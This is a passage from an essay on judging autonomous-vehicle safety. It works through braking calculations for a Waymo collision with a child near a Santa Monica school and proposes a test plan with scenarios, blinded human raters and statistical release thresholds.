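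- The Waymo lost 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car doing 15 mph before it reached her.
- The modelled human lost only 17² − 14² = 93. From 10 mph, that braking would leave 100 − 93 = 7, an impact at about 2.6 mph. She would probably do better still, because at 10 mph she covers less ground before she brakes.

These calculations are rough and assume the girl was the same distance away each time, but they show that a driver with ordinary reflexes who had slowed to 10 mph could have hit her more gently than the Waymo did, or missed her.

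Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, makes this objection in Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*. He argues that the relevant comparison is a driver who adjusts to the context, slowing near a chaotic school drop-off before any child runs out. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses "competent" to describe driving skill and "careful" to describe noticing risk in time. By these definitions, Waymo's figures are evidence that its car was competent.

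NHTSA, the federal regulator, is investigating a collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation will consider whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given these conditions, how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off time, and what the car did after the impact.

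It is unclear whether the car was speeding near the school. The crash happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. But a car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 30 feet by accelerating very gently. In that case it broke no limit, and the question is whether a careful driver would have sped up at all with children nearby.

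In Waymo's favour, 17 mph was well below the speed limit where the collision happened, and a queue of parked cars looks more dangerous in hindsight. The NTSB's account, dated 3 March, is preliminary and does not determine the cause.

Waymo says that ReD can model a driver who anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts, which is the ability needed to judge the Santa Monica crash. But Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three conflicts that all begin with another vehicle doing something wrong, and none involves a pedestrian or a school. Even if ReD models anticipation well, the simulation would have to begin a block before the girl appeared, with each driver free to choose a speed.

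### A test plan

In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) say that current testing concentrates on avoiding collisions and has no complete way to judge good driving. They propose judging a vehicle's behaviour both in single scenarios and overall, using the same measures before and after release.

**Scenarios.** Each one needs a hard limit that the car must keep and a measure of expectation on which it competes with careful human drivers. These five are a starting point:

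| Scenario | Hard limit | Compared with careful drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Slower car cuts in on a motorway | No collision that the reference driver avoids | How hard it brakes, and how early |
| Empty all-way stop, car behind | Full stop at the line | Time before it moves off |
| School at drop-off, view blocked | Speed from which it can stop for a child at the nearest hiding place | Speed before anyone appears |
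| Truck blocking the lane, solid line | No crossing without an approved exception and a clear view | Time before it passes or finds another way |
| Officer holding traffic, view briefly blocked | Stays until the officer releases it | Time to respond to the release |

The simulation should start early enough for a careful driver to do something useful, usually 10 or 20 seconds before the conflict. Each scenario also needs many variations, including some in which nothing goes wrong. Otherwise a car could pass the school scenario by braking hard beside every parked car.

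The school limit shows why copying a human driver's speed isn't enough. Suppose the nearest place where someone could be hidden is 5 metres ahead, and the brakes immediately slow the car at 7.6 metres per second squared. An AV that reacts in 0.3 seconds can stop in time from 15 mph, while a driver who takes 1.15 seconds to react can do so only from 8 mph. The AV can therefore reasonably go faster than the human driver should. If its team finds 15 mph too slow for the whole street, they have to decide openly how much risk to accept there.

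Raters watch each scenario from the position of someone affected by it, such as the driver behind, a pedestrian at the kerb or a passenger. Half the clips show the AV and half show careful local drivers, all redrawn so that raters can't tell which is which. Each clip pauses before the car acts, and the rater estimates the probability of each action it might take. After seeing what the car does, the rater says whether it should have done that. Keeping the two answers separate prevents a common traffic violation from being counted as acceptable just because raters expected it.

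The human clips are an essential control. In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), participants in a simulator judged cars that cut in front of them. Only 75% thought the human-driven car had a human driver, compared with 62.5% for two of the computer models and 12.5% for a rule-based one. All of these figures are multiples of one eighth, so the group may have been very small. Still, requiring every rater to find a car's driving natural would set a higher standard than human drivers meet.

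The car should first meet the hard limits in each scenario separately, so that handling cut-ins well can't make up for approaching a school badly. If it completes 3,000 varied simulated runs without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000 in situations like those simulated. This result doesn't apply to situations that the simulator leaves out.

To test whether the AV drives as people expect, the team might allow its average surprise to be up to half a bit above the human drivers'. At that limit, raters typically gave the AV's actions about 70% of the probability they gave to people's. The team might also allow the share of raters who disapprove to be up to 5 percentage points higher for the AV. If about a fifth of raters disapprove of the human clips, 400 judgments each of the AV and human clips leave a margin of error of more than 5 points, which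 is too wide, while 1,600 each reduce it to about 3. Repeated judgments by the same person reduce the margin less than judgments by new raters. Both limits are suggestions, and the team should set its own before seeing any results.

After release, every new version of the software should go through the whole test set again, because a change to one part can make another worse, as Waymo found with school buses.

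The company should count encounters as well as failures. If its cars had been illegally passing 1 in 200 stopped school buses, about 600 encounters without a violation would be good evidence that a repair had lowered the rate. The NTSB is investigating incidents involving Waymo cars in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after Waymo's repair.

Software can score how surprising each stop, turn and lane change in the fleet's recordings would have been to people nearby, using only what they could see. Engineers should review the highest scores each week, along with cases where a pedestrian stepped back or a driver behind braked hard. They should break the results down by city and software version, since a fleet average can hide a junction where the cars often confuse people. Recruiting a new panel of raters every six months would show whether people had come to expect the AV's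 behavior.

The team also needs to decide in advance which results will lead it to stop the cars. If a car is confirmed to have passed a school bus or entered a closed lane even once, the team should take the vehicles off that kind of road until they pass the matching scenario again. If hard braking behind the cars increases, going back to the previous software version would usually be enough.
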